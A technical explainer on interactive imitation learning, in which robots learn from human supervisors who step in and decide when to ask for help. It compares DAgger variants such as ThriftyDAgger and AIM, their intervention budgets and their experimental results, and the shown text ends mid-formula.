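# Robots that decide when to ask for help: interactive imitation learning with one supervisor and many robots

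## How a robot learns from a supervisor who steps in

Imitation learning trains a robot by example. A person performs a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces what the person did. In interactive imitation learning, the person stays involved after those demonstrations. The robot attempts the task itself, a supervisor takes control when things go wrong, and the corrections become new training data. These interventions take up the supervisor's time, but Hoque (2024), in *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets*, argues that being able to fall back on a person is the main reason companies can already run large numbers of learning robots on roads and in warehouses, because a robot that can call for help does not have to be fully reliable before it starts work.

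### Behaviour cloning and distribution shift

At every timestep the robot observes its situation (the state) and chooses an action. The robot policy, usually a neural network, is the learned rule that determines the action from the state. The simplest way to obtain a policy is behaviour cloning. The supervisor demonstrates the task, the system logs each state with the action the supervisor took, and supervised learning fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. Behaviour cloning doesn't require a numerical reward, which for a task like grasping is much harder to write than the task is to demonstrate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes learning from a fixed set of demonstrations as still a dominant approach in practice.

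A cloned policy is unreliable in states that the demonstrations don't cover. A good driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the log holds thousands of examples of driving there and almost none of driving with one wheel on the verge. The policy is slightly imperfect, so the car drifts until the view is unlike any in the log. The policy's output is then more or less arbitrary and may carry the car further out. Researchers call the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the robot visits distribution shift, and they call the resulting pile-up of mistakes compounding error.

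*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard statement of the problem. Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the supervisor visits, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the robot would make about Tε of them on average. But a mistake at step t can cause the robot to keep making mistakes for the remaining T − t steps, so the worst-case total grows as T²ε. For a task of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.1 to as many as 100.

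Ross and colleagues also showed the effect in two video games. In a kart race on a track that floats in space, a human expert supplied the steering, and more laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, so the policy learned little from them about how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., a planning program gave the demonstrations, and the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from further back, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

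Foster and colleagues later proved that the quadratic growth is partly an artefact of how one trains and analyses the clone. With a training loss based on the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the supervisor's action, the clone's error can grow only linearly with T, and interactive methods cannot in general beat it. Their result assumes, among other things, a deterministic supervisor whose behaviour the policy can represent exactly. Robots are a harder case because their actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the error of every smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps out disturbances. Two techniques now common in robot learning reduced the error in their simulations.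 One is committing to several actions at a time, and the other is using diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise step by step. But they also proved that where the system may be unstable, no method can avoid the exponential growth from demonstrations alone. The T² bound by itself is therefore a weaker argument for keeping a supervisor involved than the older papers suggest, but the results for continuous actions still support keeping one for physical robots.

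### DAgger and the price of a label

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. It collects the supervisor's actions in the states that the robot itself reaches:

1. The supervisor demonstrates the task, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. The robot runs this policy. For every state it visits, the supervisor supplies the action they would have taken there.
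3. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the policy that does best on a validation test is the result.

Optionally, the robot executes the supervisor's action instead of its own with probability β at each timestep, and β shrinks from round to round. This keeps the early policies, which make more mistakes, from leading the robot into irrelevant states.

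After enough rounds, DAgger guarantees that the best policy's loss exceeds the supervisor's by at most roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states collected along the way and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the supervisor acts from then on. When the supervisor can get back on course quickly, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T if one mistake ruins the task, and the bound is then no better than the quadratic one. In the kart race, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of DAgger and never after fifteen.

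Step 2 takes a lot of the supervisor's time. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured the supervisor's workload as the number of states for which an algorithm needs an answer. DAgger needs one for every state it collects, which in their driving simulator came to as many as 390,000 per round. Their supervisor was a program. A person answering at the simulator's rate of 30 control steps a second would need more than three and a half hours without a break to finish a round of that size.

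The person's answers would probably also be poor, because the wheel in their hands does not move the car while the policy drives, and people steer badly without that feedback. Letting them drive some of the time does not solve this. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that when control switches randomly between person and policy at each timestep, the person experiences it as lag in the controls and may start to over-correct. In their simulated driving task, DAgger's performance became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control most of the time, and they suspect that worsening labels caused this.

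### Who decides when to step in

Kelly and colleagues instead proposed HG-DAgger, a human-gated method. The supervisor watches the robot and takes over when they judge that it has entered an unsafe state. They have sole control while they steer the robot back to safety, and then they hand control back. The algorithm records the supervisor's actions only while the supervisor is in control. One unbroken stretch of supervisor control is called an intervention, and the handover that begins it is called a context switch.

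Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. The driver took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Over the test drives, the policy from behaviour cloning left the road six times and hit one obstacle. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Because these counts are so small, the researchers treat the result as little more than a reason for further testing.

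To provide these better labels, the supervisor has to watch constantly, even when nothing is happening. Kelly and colleagues note that the method does not suit settings where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it. Late reactions are common enough that *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) builds them into its learning method, modelling a supervisor who steps in only once the robot's accumulated error has passed a threshold. People may also be unreliable judges of when to return control, according to *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), which introduces an algorithm that keeps the robot's requests for help within a budget.

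One supervisor cannot watch several robots closely at once. While the supervisor looks at one robot out of ten, any of the other nine may be failing. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) reject human-gated learning for large fleets because earlier studies found that people cannot concentrate on many robots at once and that they tire.

In robot-gated learning, the robot instead monitors itself and calls the supervisor, who can do other work in the meantime, including helping another robot. Human takeover and robot requests both remain in use, and a recent survey, *Physical AI* (2026), lists them alongside DAgger's labelling as methods that trade off coverage, safety and the expert's effort. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) is also motivated by the burden of constant watching, and uses a model that estimates progress on the task to trigger the call. All such schemes are difficult because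 the robot has to recognise trouble without being able to check its own action against the supervisor's.

### Three early robot-gated rules

SafeDAgger, from Zhang and Cho, trains a classifier alongside the policy. The classifier uses the policy's internal representation of the camera image to predict whether the policy's steering would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set threshold. It needs the supervisor's answers only during training. The supervisor drives whenever the classifier predicts a disagreement, and the policy drives otherwise. Only the states where the classifier predicts a disagreement are added to the training data.

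Zhang and Cho chose the threshold so that roughly a fifth of the initial examples counted as unsafe. On the test tracks, a policy trained only by behaviour cloning drove without fault when the classifier could call in the supervisor, which then drove about 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy managed without help. But the supervisor was again a program, so a handover took no effort and could last a single timestep. In one extra run, the classifier predicted disagreement a second in advance, with similar results, though a second is still not much time for a person who has to put down other work.

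Disagreement is also only a rough measure of danger. A small deviation from the supervisor's action can cause a crash near a wall, while a large one may be harmless in open space, so a single threshold cannot suit both. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) raised this objection in *EnsembleDAgger* and added a test of how familiar the robot's current state is. They trained several copies of the policy, whose actions differ more in states where training data is sparse. They call the variance among these actions "doubt"; later work uses the same quantity to estimate novelty, meaning how unlike the training data a state is. The robot may act only if its doubt and its disagreement with the supervisor are each below a set threshold.

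In a comparison of the two tests, each selected an equally large set of states in which the policy was allowed to control a simulated pendulum. The doubt test selected states near the training data, while the disagreement test selected a scattered set that included dangerous states where the policy matched the expert by luck. In a simulated running task, the doubt test also produced a better policy for the same loss of performance during training.

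As published, however, EnsembleDAgger requires the supervisor to be present throughout, because the disagreement test uses the supervisor's real action and the supervisor acts whenever doubt is high. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes it as a method in which the expert gives an action at every timestep. Later robot-gated methods adopted the doubt test without the disagreement test. Menda and colleagues also left two other problems unsolved. They set the thresholds by hand, and they acknowledged that familiar states can still be dangerous where the task itself leads close to failure.

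Kelly and colleagues found one way to set a threshold for the policy's uncertainty. They recorded the uncertainty each time a human driver took over, and averaged the last quarter of those values. Simulated cars that started in states below this threshold had about a twelfth of the collision rate of cars that started above it. This is decent evidence that the policy is more uncertain in more dangerous states, at least in this driving task.

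The third rule, from *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), changes when an intervention ends. SafeDAgger returns control to the robot as soon as its classifier predicts agreement, which may be almost at once, and the robot may need help again a moment later. *LazyDAgger* still uses the classifier to request help, but once the supervisor is acting, it compares the supervisor's actual action with the one the policy would have taken. It returns control only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. The gap between the two thresholds helps avoid constant switching, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. *LazyDAgger* also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions during training, so that the robot sees corrections from a wider range of states.

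In three simulated locomotion tasks with programs as supervisors, LazyDAgger needed 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. In a physical test with a human supervisor, a robot had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. It used a fixed policy cloned from 20 demonstrations, so that only the rule for getting help varied. The robot succeeded in none of ten trials without help, two with SafeDAgger's rule and eight with LazyDAgger's. Ten trials per rule is few, though the gap is large. The person performed somewhat more actions under LazyDAgger (43 against 34), but control switched 21 times instead of 53. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot did not ask for help when it should have, and a stricter rule for handing back control would not fix that.

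### What an intervention costs

Whether fewer, longer interventions are a good bargain depends on what a switch costs. The supervisor has to stop other work, take hold of the controls and understand the scene before doing anything useful. The ThriftyDAgger paper defines supervisor burden as

B = C(L + I)

where C is the expected number of context switches from robot to supervisor in an episode, L is the switching delay (taking control and giving it back, added together) and I is the expected number of supervisor actions per intervention. The unit is the timestep, and each action takes one. The LazyDAgger paper has an earlier version that counts switches in both directions separately, but the idea is the same.

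In a hypothetical case, a robot arm sorts parcels with one-second timesteps and a switching delay of 20 seconds. Under one rule it asks for help 12 times a shift and gets 5 actions each time, so the supervisor's burden is 12 × (20 + 5) = 300 seconds. Under another it asks 4 times and gets 15 actions each time, so the burden is 4 × (20 + 15) = 140 seconds. The supervisor performs 60 actions either way. With a one-second delay, the burdens would be 72 and 64 seconds, and the choice of rule would hardly matter. From the cloth-folding counts, Hoque and colleagues calculated that LazyDAgger's fewer handovers saved more time than its extra actions took, as long as each handover took longer than 0.28 of the time needed for one action.

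The formula counts only the time the supervisor spends helping. It leaves out time spent watching and whatever happens to the robot between its request and the supervisor's arrival. The LazyDAgger paper assumes that the robot can pause the task during a handover. An arm above a parcel bin can usually pause, but a moving vehicle may not be able to.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff for robots that navigate on their own. Frequent requests for help add to the operator's workload, while late ones can lead to long stoppages or irreversible failure. The robot in the study uses records of past interventions to learn to ask when help is likely to be useful.

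SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and LazyDAgger all assume one robot and a supervisor who is free to answer. When there are more robots than supervisors, several may ask for help at once, and something has to determine which one the supervisor helps first. Suppose two of the parcel arms, both following the second rule, ask at the same moment. The burden is 70 seconds whichever goes first, but the other arm waits at least 35 seconds, which is much worse if it is about to drop something than if it is standing still. In the Fleet-DAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues treat this choice as the central problem of supervising a fleet, since each assignment affects the robots left without help as well as the one that receives it.

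## ThriftyDAgger: asking within a budget

Early robot-gated rules required a person to set the thresholds by hand and gave the robot no good way to recognise danger in a familiar place. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses both problems. The robot asks for help when its state is unfamiliar or when it estimates that it is likely to fail. The supervisor sets only the intervention budget α, the share of timesteps at which the robot should request an intervention. With α = 0.01, the robot should ask about once every 100 timesteps.

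### Novelty and risk

Like EnsembleDAgger, ThriftyDAgger estimates a state's novelty from disagreement among several copies of the policy. Hoque and colleagues train five neural networks, each on its own random sample of the supervisor's data, and every network proposes an action for the current state. An action is a list of numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. The algorithm computes the variance of each number across the five networks and averages these variances. If the five proposals for a sideways movement are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, their variance is 0.004. If the proposals are −1.0, −0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, their variance is about 0.58, and the supervisor's data probably contains little that resembles this state.

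Novelty alone misses what Hoque and colleagues call bottlenecks, such as bringing a fork close to someone's mouth or putting an object on a shelf without disturbing the things around it. Every demonstration passes through the bottleneck, so the state is familiar, but a small error there can ruin the attempt. Predicted disagreement with the supervisor, which SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger use, is too rough a measure of danger to fill this gap. ThriftyDAgger therefore estimates the robot's chance of success directly. The quantity it estimates is

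Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ g(sₜ) + γ g(sₜ₊₁) + γ² g(sₜ₊₂) + … ]

where g(s) is 1 if the task is complete in state s and 0 otherwise. The expectation E averages over what could happen if the robot takes action aₜ in state sₜ and follows its own policy from then on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a later success counts for a little less. An episode ends at the first success, which means that at most one term of the sum is non-zero and Q is a discounted probability of success. Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999. A certain success 100 steps away is then worth 0.99, so the discount hardly matters in tasks of this length. A neural network learns an estimate of Q, written Q̂, and the risk is

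Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q̂(s, a).

Nobody can supply the true probability for each state, so the network learns from its own estimate one step later, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. For a recorded step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, the training target is

y = 1 if the task is complete in sₜ, and otherwise y = γ Q̂(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁)),

where π is the robot policy. Training reduces the squared difference between Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) and y. High values spread backwards from the goal, first to the states just before it and then to earlier ones. The target always uses the action that the robot would take next, even when the supervisor performed the recorded step, so the network estimates the robot's chances and not the supervisor's.

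The network also needs training examples in which the robot fails. *Scalable Supervision for Safe and Efficient Online Robot Learning* (Balakrishna, 2022), a dissertation by one of the algorithm's designers, specifies that the network trains on steps from both robot control and supervisor control. In the simulated experiments, the robot also ran ten test episodes every 2,000 timesteps to supply more of this data.

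The formula has no explicit target of zero for a failed attempt. If the robot is permanently stuck, each update only multiplies the estimate by 0.9999, so it may take a long time to fall. The risk scores could therefore be quite inaccurate as probabilities. Hoque and colleagues argue that this kind of estimate only has to separate risky states from the rest, which is much easier than guiding the robot's actions. The inaccuracy also matters less because their method of setting the threshold for requests uses only the order of the scores.

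### When the robot asks and when it gets control back

While the robot is in control, it requests an intervention if novelty exceeds one threshold or risk exceeds another. The risk score therefore affects the decision only in states that are not novel, which is sensible because the network has no basis for a good risk estimate far from its training data. On their project page, Hoque and colleagues show one request of each kind from early in training, when the robot was learning to pick up a ring. In one episode, the robot missed the grasp and ended up in a novel state. In the other, the ring started in an awkward position that the policy could not yet handle, and the risk score triggered the request.

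ThriftyDAgger returns control to the robot only when two quantities are both below their thresholds: the risk, and the squared difference between the supervisor's action and the action the policy would have taken. Agreement with the supervisor suggests that the state is familiar enough for the risk estimate to be meaningful. As in LazyDAgger, the threshold for returning control is stricter than the one for requesting help.

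Neither the supervisor nor the programmer has to choose these four thresholds. ThriftyDAgger computes them from data and updates them after every episode:

- The novelty threshold for requests is the (1 − α) quantile of the novelty scores of all states the robot has visited, meaning the value that a fraction α of the scores exceed.
- The risk threshold for requests is the (1 − α) quantile of the risk scores of the same states.
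- The risk threshold for returning control is the median of those risk scores.
- The action threshold for returning control is the policy's average squared difference from the supervisor on states the supervisor has visited.

Suppose the robot has visited 2,000 states and α is 0.01. The algorithm sets the risk threshold just below the 20 highest risk scores (1% of 2,000), for example at 0.70. It sets the novelty threshold the same way, at 0.05. In the next episode, the robot reaches a state with risk 0.40 and novelty 0.02 and carries on. It would ask for help if the risk were 0.75 or the novelty 0.08. Suppose it asks and the median risk in its history is 0.30. The supervisor starts to correct the grasp and the risk falls to 0.50. The robot would not have asked for help at 0.50, but the supervisor keeps control until the risk is below 0.30 and the robot's proposed action is close to the supervisor's.

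After the episode, the algorithm retrains the policy and the risk network, which changes the scores. If the policy has improved and the lowest of the 20 highest risk scores is now 0.45, the robot will ask for help in a state with risk 0.50, which it would previously have handled alone.

### Experiments with one robot

The main test was a simulated peg insertion task. A robot arm had to pick up a ring from a random starting position and thread it over a fixed cylinder within 175 actions. A human supervisor first gave 30 demonstrations, totaling 2,687 actions. Each interactive method then trained for 10,000 timesteps, with the supervisor using a keyboard to steer the arm whenever they had control. Hoque and colleagues set α to 0.01 for ThriftyDAgger and for two reduced versions, one without the novelty test and one without the risk test. After training, each policy attempted the task 100 times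 without help.

| Method | Successes in 100 attempts | Interventions in training | Supervisor actions in 10,000 timesteps | Actions per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 334 | 1,540 | 4.6 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 82 | 996 | 12.1 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 124 | 1,705 | 13.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 60 | 2,555 | 42.6 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 87 | 936 | 10.8 |
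| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 84 | 4,153 | 49.4 |

The fourth column is the supervisor's total actions, as given in the paper's appendix, minus the 2,687 demonstrated ones. In every row, adding the robot's own actions gives exactly 10,000.

ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 57, even though the supervisor watched throughout with HG-DAgger and chose when to step in. Chance alone would not usually produce a difference this large between two fixed policies. But a second training run, with new interventions from the supervisor, might produce different policies, and the 100 attempts don't measure how different they would be.

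Hoque and colleagues take the result to mean that the robot's requests were as informative as interventions chosen by a person who knew the task. The amount of data may also explain the result, since ThriftyDAgger collected more than twice as many corrective actions as HG-DAgger. But quantity can't fully explain the differences between methods. Behaviour cloning succeeded 24 times after training on 4,004 demonstrated actions, and SafeDAgger did no better with 4,227 actions in total, while LazyDAgger succeeded twice as often with 3,683. Both the timing and the amount of help probably contributed to ThriftyDAgger's lead, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

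The same problem affects the two reduced versions. Removing the risk test changes when the robot asks for help, but it also removes the risk condition for returning control to the robot. With both gone, the supervisor performed less than a quarter as many actions. So the drop from 73 to 49 doesn't separately measure how much it helps to ask when risk is high.

Hoque and colleagues also tested the trained policies with the supervisor available to help. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, SafeDAgger in 17 and LazyDAgger in 11. Without the novelty test, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in only 12 and asked for help much less often, which is more direct evidence that the novelty test detects trouble that the risk score misses. Without the risk test, it succeeded in 18.

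A second simulated task, stacking one block on another, was harder. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 56, so the human-gated method was level or slightly ahead. LazyDAgger's policy succeeded in 40 and SafeDAgger's in 3. Removing the risk test lowered ThriftyDAgger's successes to 31, and removing the novelty test instead lowered them to 8, a much larger drop than the same change caused in peg insertion.

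The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. The policy's only input was camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 timesteps of interactive training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and HG-DAgger's in 10 of 15. A behaviour cloning policy never succeeded. With help available, both interactive methods succeeded every time. A difference of two successes in 15 attempts is too small to rank the interactive methods, and Hoque and colleagues call their success rates comparable. In one of ThriftyDAgger's failures, the robot stalled at the second peg, then got free and passed all four, but ran out of time before reaching the final position.

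### What the budget limits

A budget of 1% sounds as if the supervisor would rarely be busy. In the peg insertion experiment, the supervisor was in control for 42% of the timesteps, against 17% with HG-DAgger and 10% with LazyDAgger. In block stacking it was again 42%. Three robots learning at this rate would together need more than one person's full attention. (The paper's own study of one person with three robots used a faster version of the task.)

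The budget applies only to requests, so an intervention may last for any number of actions. ThriftyDAgger's interventions averaged about 49 actions, and the table suggests that the risk score makes them long. Interventions averaged more than 40 actions in both versions that include the score and 11 in the version without it. The requirement that risk fall below the median is demanding because the robot has to reach a state safer than half of those it has visited. Hoque and colleagues note that a user can change the length of interventions by choosing a different quantile. After training, the supervisor's share of control fell to about 20%.

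Even the number of requests was not clearly within the budget. Hoque and colleagues report that novelty triggered switches at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%, and describe both as approximately within the 1% target. If no switch counts twice, the total is 1.94%, nearly double the target. A total above 1% is to be expected because each test separately selects the worst 1% of past states. Together they select between 1% of states, if both flag the same ones, and 2%, if they have none in common. In the example above, the tests would flag between 20 and 40 of the 2,000 past states. A user who wanted at most 1% in total could give each test half the budget.

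The reported rates do not quite match the totals in the appendix. ThriftyDAgger's 84 interventions come to 0.84% of all timesteps, or 1.44% of those in which the robot acted. The instructions published with the code define the budget in the second way, as the ratio of switches to the robot's own actions, and by that definition the robot exceeded its budget by 44%. The reported rates would match the totals if roughly a third of the switches exceeded both thresholds and were counted under both headings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

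Two other features of the method could push the rate away from its target. First, the thresholds are quantiles of scores from states the robot has already visited, and the policy may visit different states after each update. Second, the published pseudocode adds a state to the robot's history only if the robot acts there, so the history lacks many of the worst scores, which come from states where the robot asks for help. That would lower the next thresholds and lead to more requests, although the test episodes without help put some of these states back.

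Hoque and colleagues set α to 0.01 in their experiments and left the effect of other values to future work. They suggest that the budget could vary with the supervisor's availability, for instance with a lower budget at night, or a higher one in training than in later use. Such a schedule would reliably control the supervisor's workload only if the length of interventions were also predictable.

### When fewer interventions justify longer ones

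Hoque and colleagues justify a budget on requests by arguing that, when switching is slow, the supervisor's burden depends mostly on the number of interventions. Their formula, B = C(L + I), can be used to calculate how long the switching delay L must be before ThriftyDAgger burdens the supervisor less than LazyDAgger.

Their main results give averages per episode. ThriftyDAgger had 0.88 interventions and 43.6 supervisor actions, and LazyDAgger had 1.46 interventions and 13.2 actions. These action counts cover a whole episode, so they already equal C × I. The two burdens are equal when

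0.88 L + 43.6 = 1.46 L + 13.2,

which gives L ≈ 52 timesteps. If the supervisor performs one action a second, each intervention would need 52 seconds of switching before ThriftyDAgger saved any time.

However, these averages include only successful episodes. Hoque and colleagues left out failed episodes because these run to the time limit and would distort the counts. With the supervisor's help during training, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 76 of 86 episodes and LazyDAgger in 37 of 67. The averages therefore leave out about 28 of LazyDAgger's 82 interventions and about half of its supervisor actions.

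Dividing each method's totals by its number of successes includes this effort. By this measure, ThriftyDAgger needed 1.11 interventions and 54.6 actions per success, while LazyDAgger needed 2.22 interventions and 26.9 actions. The break-even delay falls to about 25 timesteps.

ThriftyDAgger had 84 interventions and 4,153 supervisor actions in its 10,000 timesteps, while LazyDAgger had 82 interventions and 996 actions. Both of ThriftyDAgger's raw totals are higher, so by this measure it burdens the supervisor more than LazyDAgger no matter how long the delay is.

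Which figure to use depends on what the supervisor's time is for. If the aim is to complete tasks, the calculation per success is the fairest, because it includes the time spent on failures. If the question is how much of a fixed shift the robot will take up, the raw totals apply, and LazyDAgger takes less of the supervisor's time at any delay. None of these figures account for the better policy ThriftyDAgger produced, which will need less help later. In block stacking, the first two calculations give break-even delays of about 20 and about 3 timesteps, and the third gives none, so the break-even delay also varies a lot with the task.

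Balakrishna made the same kind of calculation for LazyDAgger against SafeDAgger and called the result the cutoff latency. It ranged from 0 to 7.6 timesteps in three simulated locomotion tasks and was 1.5 in simulated cloth smoothing. These figures are for a switch in one direction, so the largest corresponds to about 15 timesteps for taking control and giving it back. LazyDAgger's longer interventions were therefore fairly likely to be worthwhile compared with SafeDAgger's. ThriftyDAgger's are worthwhile only if switching is slow or the performance gain justifies the extra time.

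The formula leaves out time spent watching, which matters in the comparison with HG-DAgger because its supervisor has to pay attention for all 10,000 timesteps. ThriftyDAgger requires 4,153 actions plus 84 switching delays, which total less than 10,000 timesteps as long as each delay is under about 70. Per success, the limit is about 60 timesteps, because HG-DAgger succeeded in all 83 of its training episodes. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger took less of the supervisor's time in peg insertion than either alternative when the delay was between about 25 and 60 timesteps.

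All of these delays are hypothetical, because waiting had no consequences in the peg insertion experiment. When the robot asked for help, the simulator paused until the supervisor pressed a key. Hoque and colleagues did this so that slow typing would not affect the results and the program would not record inaction as a choice to do nothing. This was a reasonable way to collect clean training data, but it meant that nothing could fall or drift while the robot waited, and a supervisor who took a minute to respond would have produced the same results as one who took a second. The experiment therefore measures how useful the interventions were once they began, not whether the robot asked early enough for a person who was busy elsewhere.

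### The weakness of a relative threshold

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds for requesting help by ranking states against those the robot has already visited. This lets it keep the number of requests near a budget without knowing in advance how hard the task is, but it also means that no particular level of danger guarantees a request.

Suppose the robot in the earlier example develops a loose gripper, and its risk scores rise from mostly below 0.70 to between 0.80 and 0.95 in every state. In the next episode, every score exceeds the old threshold, so the robot asks for help immediately. But the threshold rises as more of these dangerous states enter the robot's history. If they make up a tenth of the history and their scores are evenly spread, the riskiest 1% of all states are the riskiest tenth of the dangerous ones, and the threshold is about 0.935. The robot now acts alone at a risk of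 0.93, where it estimates a 7% chance of success. If dangerous states eventually make up the whole history, the median also rises, to about 0.875, and the supervisor may have to return control to a robot that will probably fail.

A fixed threshold, such as asking whenever risk exceeds 0.70, would keep the robot asking, but it would ignore the budget, and some requests will have to go unanswered when the supervisor's time is limited. The more serious problem is that ThriftyDAgger lets the robot only ask or carry on, so a robot that is in danger but outside the worst 1% carries on. Where standing still is safe, the robot could instead stop without calling anyone, so that a limit on requests would not force it to act.

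The opposite problem arises when the robot is doing well. Some states are always the worst 1%, even if all of them are safe, so a competent robot keeps asking. In an episode of 900 timesteps, a 1% rate for a single test allows nine flagged states, enough for a request in almost every episode. This fits the results in *Reward-DAgger*, which retested ThriftyDAgger on four tasks with a real robot arm and a large pretrained policy, and found that it often asked for help during attempts that were succeeding, particularly in the early rounds.

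After two rounds of corrections, ThriftyDAgger's success rate without help fell from 65% to 55% in stacking blocks, but rose from 20% to 25% in putting a marker in a cup, from 35% to 50% in moving a slice of bread, and from 75% to 80% in emptying a basket. The rival method ended ahead on three of the four tasks. Each rate comes from 20 attempts, so the fall in block stacking amounts to two attempts. Unlike in the original setup, the supervisor kept control until the end of the episode once the robot had asked for help. False alarms therefore took up more of the supervisor's time, and ThriftyDAgger's rule for returning control had no effect.

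Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, object that a person has to set the intervention rate by hand and that the criterion does not adjust as the robot becomes proficient. ThriftyDAgger does adjust its thresholds, but it does so to keep the rate of requests constant, whereas a supervisor watching the robot would step in less often as it improved.

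## Learning when a supervisor would step in: AIM and ConformalDAgger

Cai and colleagues designed the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) to reproduce a supervisor's decisions about when to step in, without the supervisor having to watch the robot. A network learns to predict whether the supervisor would take over in the robot's current state, and the robot asks for help when the prediction is high enough.

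### Where disagreement misleads

Cai and colleagues illustrate their case against novelty with two drives in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In one, the car in front of a novice policy suddenly turns right. The supervisor decides that the robot needs help, but the copies of the policy choose similar actions, so the novelty estimate stays below its threshold. In the other, a proficient policy enters a curve it can handle, but the estimate crosses the threshold. Copies that learn from the same data can make the same mistake, and they can also steer differently in ways that don't affect the outcome.

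Two selected drives show that these errors happen, but not how often. The example also uses a fixed threshold on disagreement alone, as in EnsembleDAgger. ThriftyDAgger has a separate risk score to detect danger in familiar states, so the turning car is a weaker objection to ThriftyDAgger than to methods that rely on novelty alone.

Disagreement is also misleading where a state has several good actions. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by going either way round a circle. Where the paths divide, some copies of the policy go left and others go right, so they disagree strongly even though their training data covers that state well. Diff-DAgger instead uses a single diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise. To check a planned action, it adds random noise to the action and measures how accurately the policy can remove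 it. The error is low for actions like the supervisor's, whichever path they follow. In most of the tasks, the robot asks for help when the error exceeds 99% of the errors on the supervisor's data.

In one simulated task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block into position. The demonstrations came from two programs that preferred opposite directions of rotation. Lee and colleagues ran 100 attempts per method without help and recorded when the robot would have asked for it. Diff-DAgger flagged every failed attempt, ThriftyDAgger 58% of them and EnsembleDAgger 29%. Diff-DAgger also raised false alarms in 48% of successful attempts, compared with 34% for ThriftyDAgger and 10% for EnsembleDAgger. Lee and colleagues suspect that the ensembles missed failures because their copies of the policy already disagreed on the training data, which raised the threshold for asking for help.

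When only one program gave demonstrations, both ensemble methods flagged every failure but also at least 89% of the successes. Diff-DAgger flagged 83% of the failures and 8% of the successes. It did less well on a real arm. *Reward-DAgger* found that Diff-DAgger, like ThriftyDAgger, often asked for help during successful attempts, and that it did no better than the progress-based rule on any of the four tasks.

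*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) still uses novelty as the signal, but measures it as the distance to the K-th nearest state that the supervisor has labelled. This avoids the problem that arises when a state has several good actions, but the method would still miss a dangerous state close to the supervisor's data.

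### How AIM scores an action

AIM starts with one or two episodes in which the supervisor watches and takes over at will. This provides the first data for a network that estimates a score G(s, a). A higher score means that the supervisor is more likely to intervene if the robot takes action a in state s. For each state in which the supervisor has acted, training compares the supervisor's action aₕ with the action aᵣ that the current robot policy would take. The network minimises the average of

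(G(s, aₕ) + 1)² + f(aᵣ, aₕ) · (G(s, aᵣ) − 1)²

where f is 1 if the squared difference between the two actions exceeds a threshold ε, and 0 otherwise. This pulls the score of the supervisor's action towards −1, and the score of the robot's action towards +1 if it differs enough.

Suppose the supervisor steers at −0.8 to avoid a roadblock, the robot would steer at 0, and ε is 0.1. The squared difference is 0.64, above ε, so training pushes the score of the robot's action towards +1. After more training, the robot would steer at −0.75. The squared difference is then only 0.0025, so the robot's action no longer gets the +1 label, and it probably scores close to −1 because it is similar to the supervisor's.

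These labels exist only for states in which the supervisor has acted. To extend the score to other states, AIM adds a temporal-difference loss, which makes the score of each recorded step consistent with the scores available one step later:

(G(s, a) − γ max G(s′, a′))²

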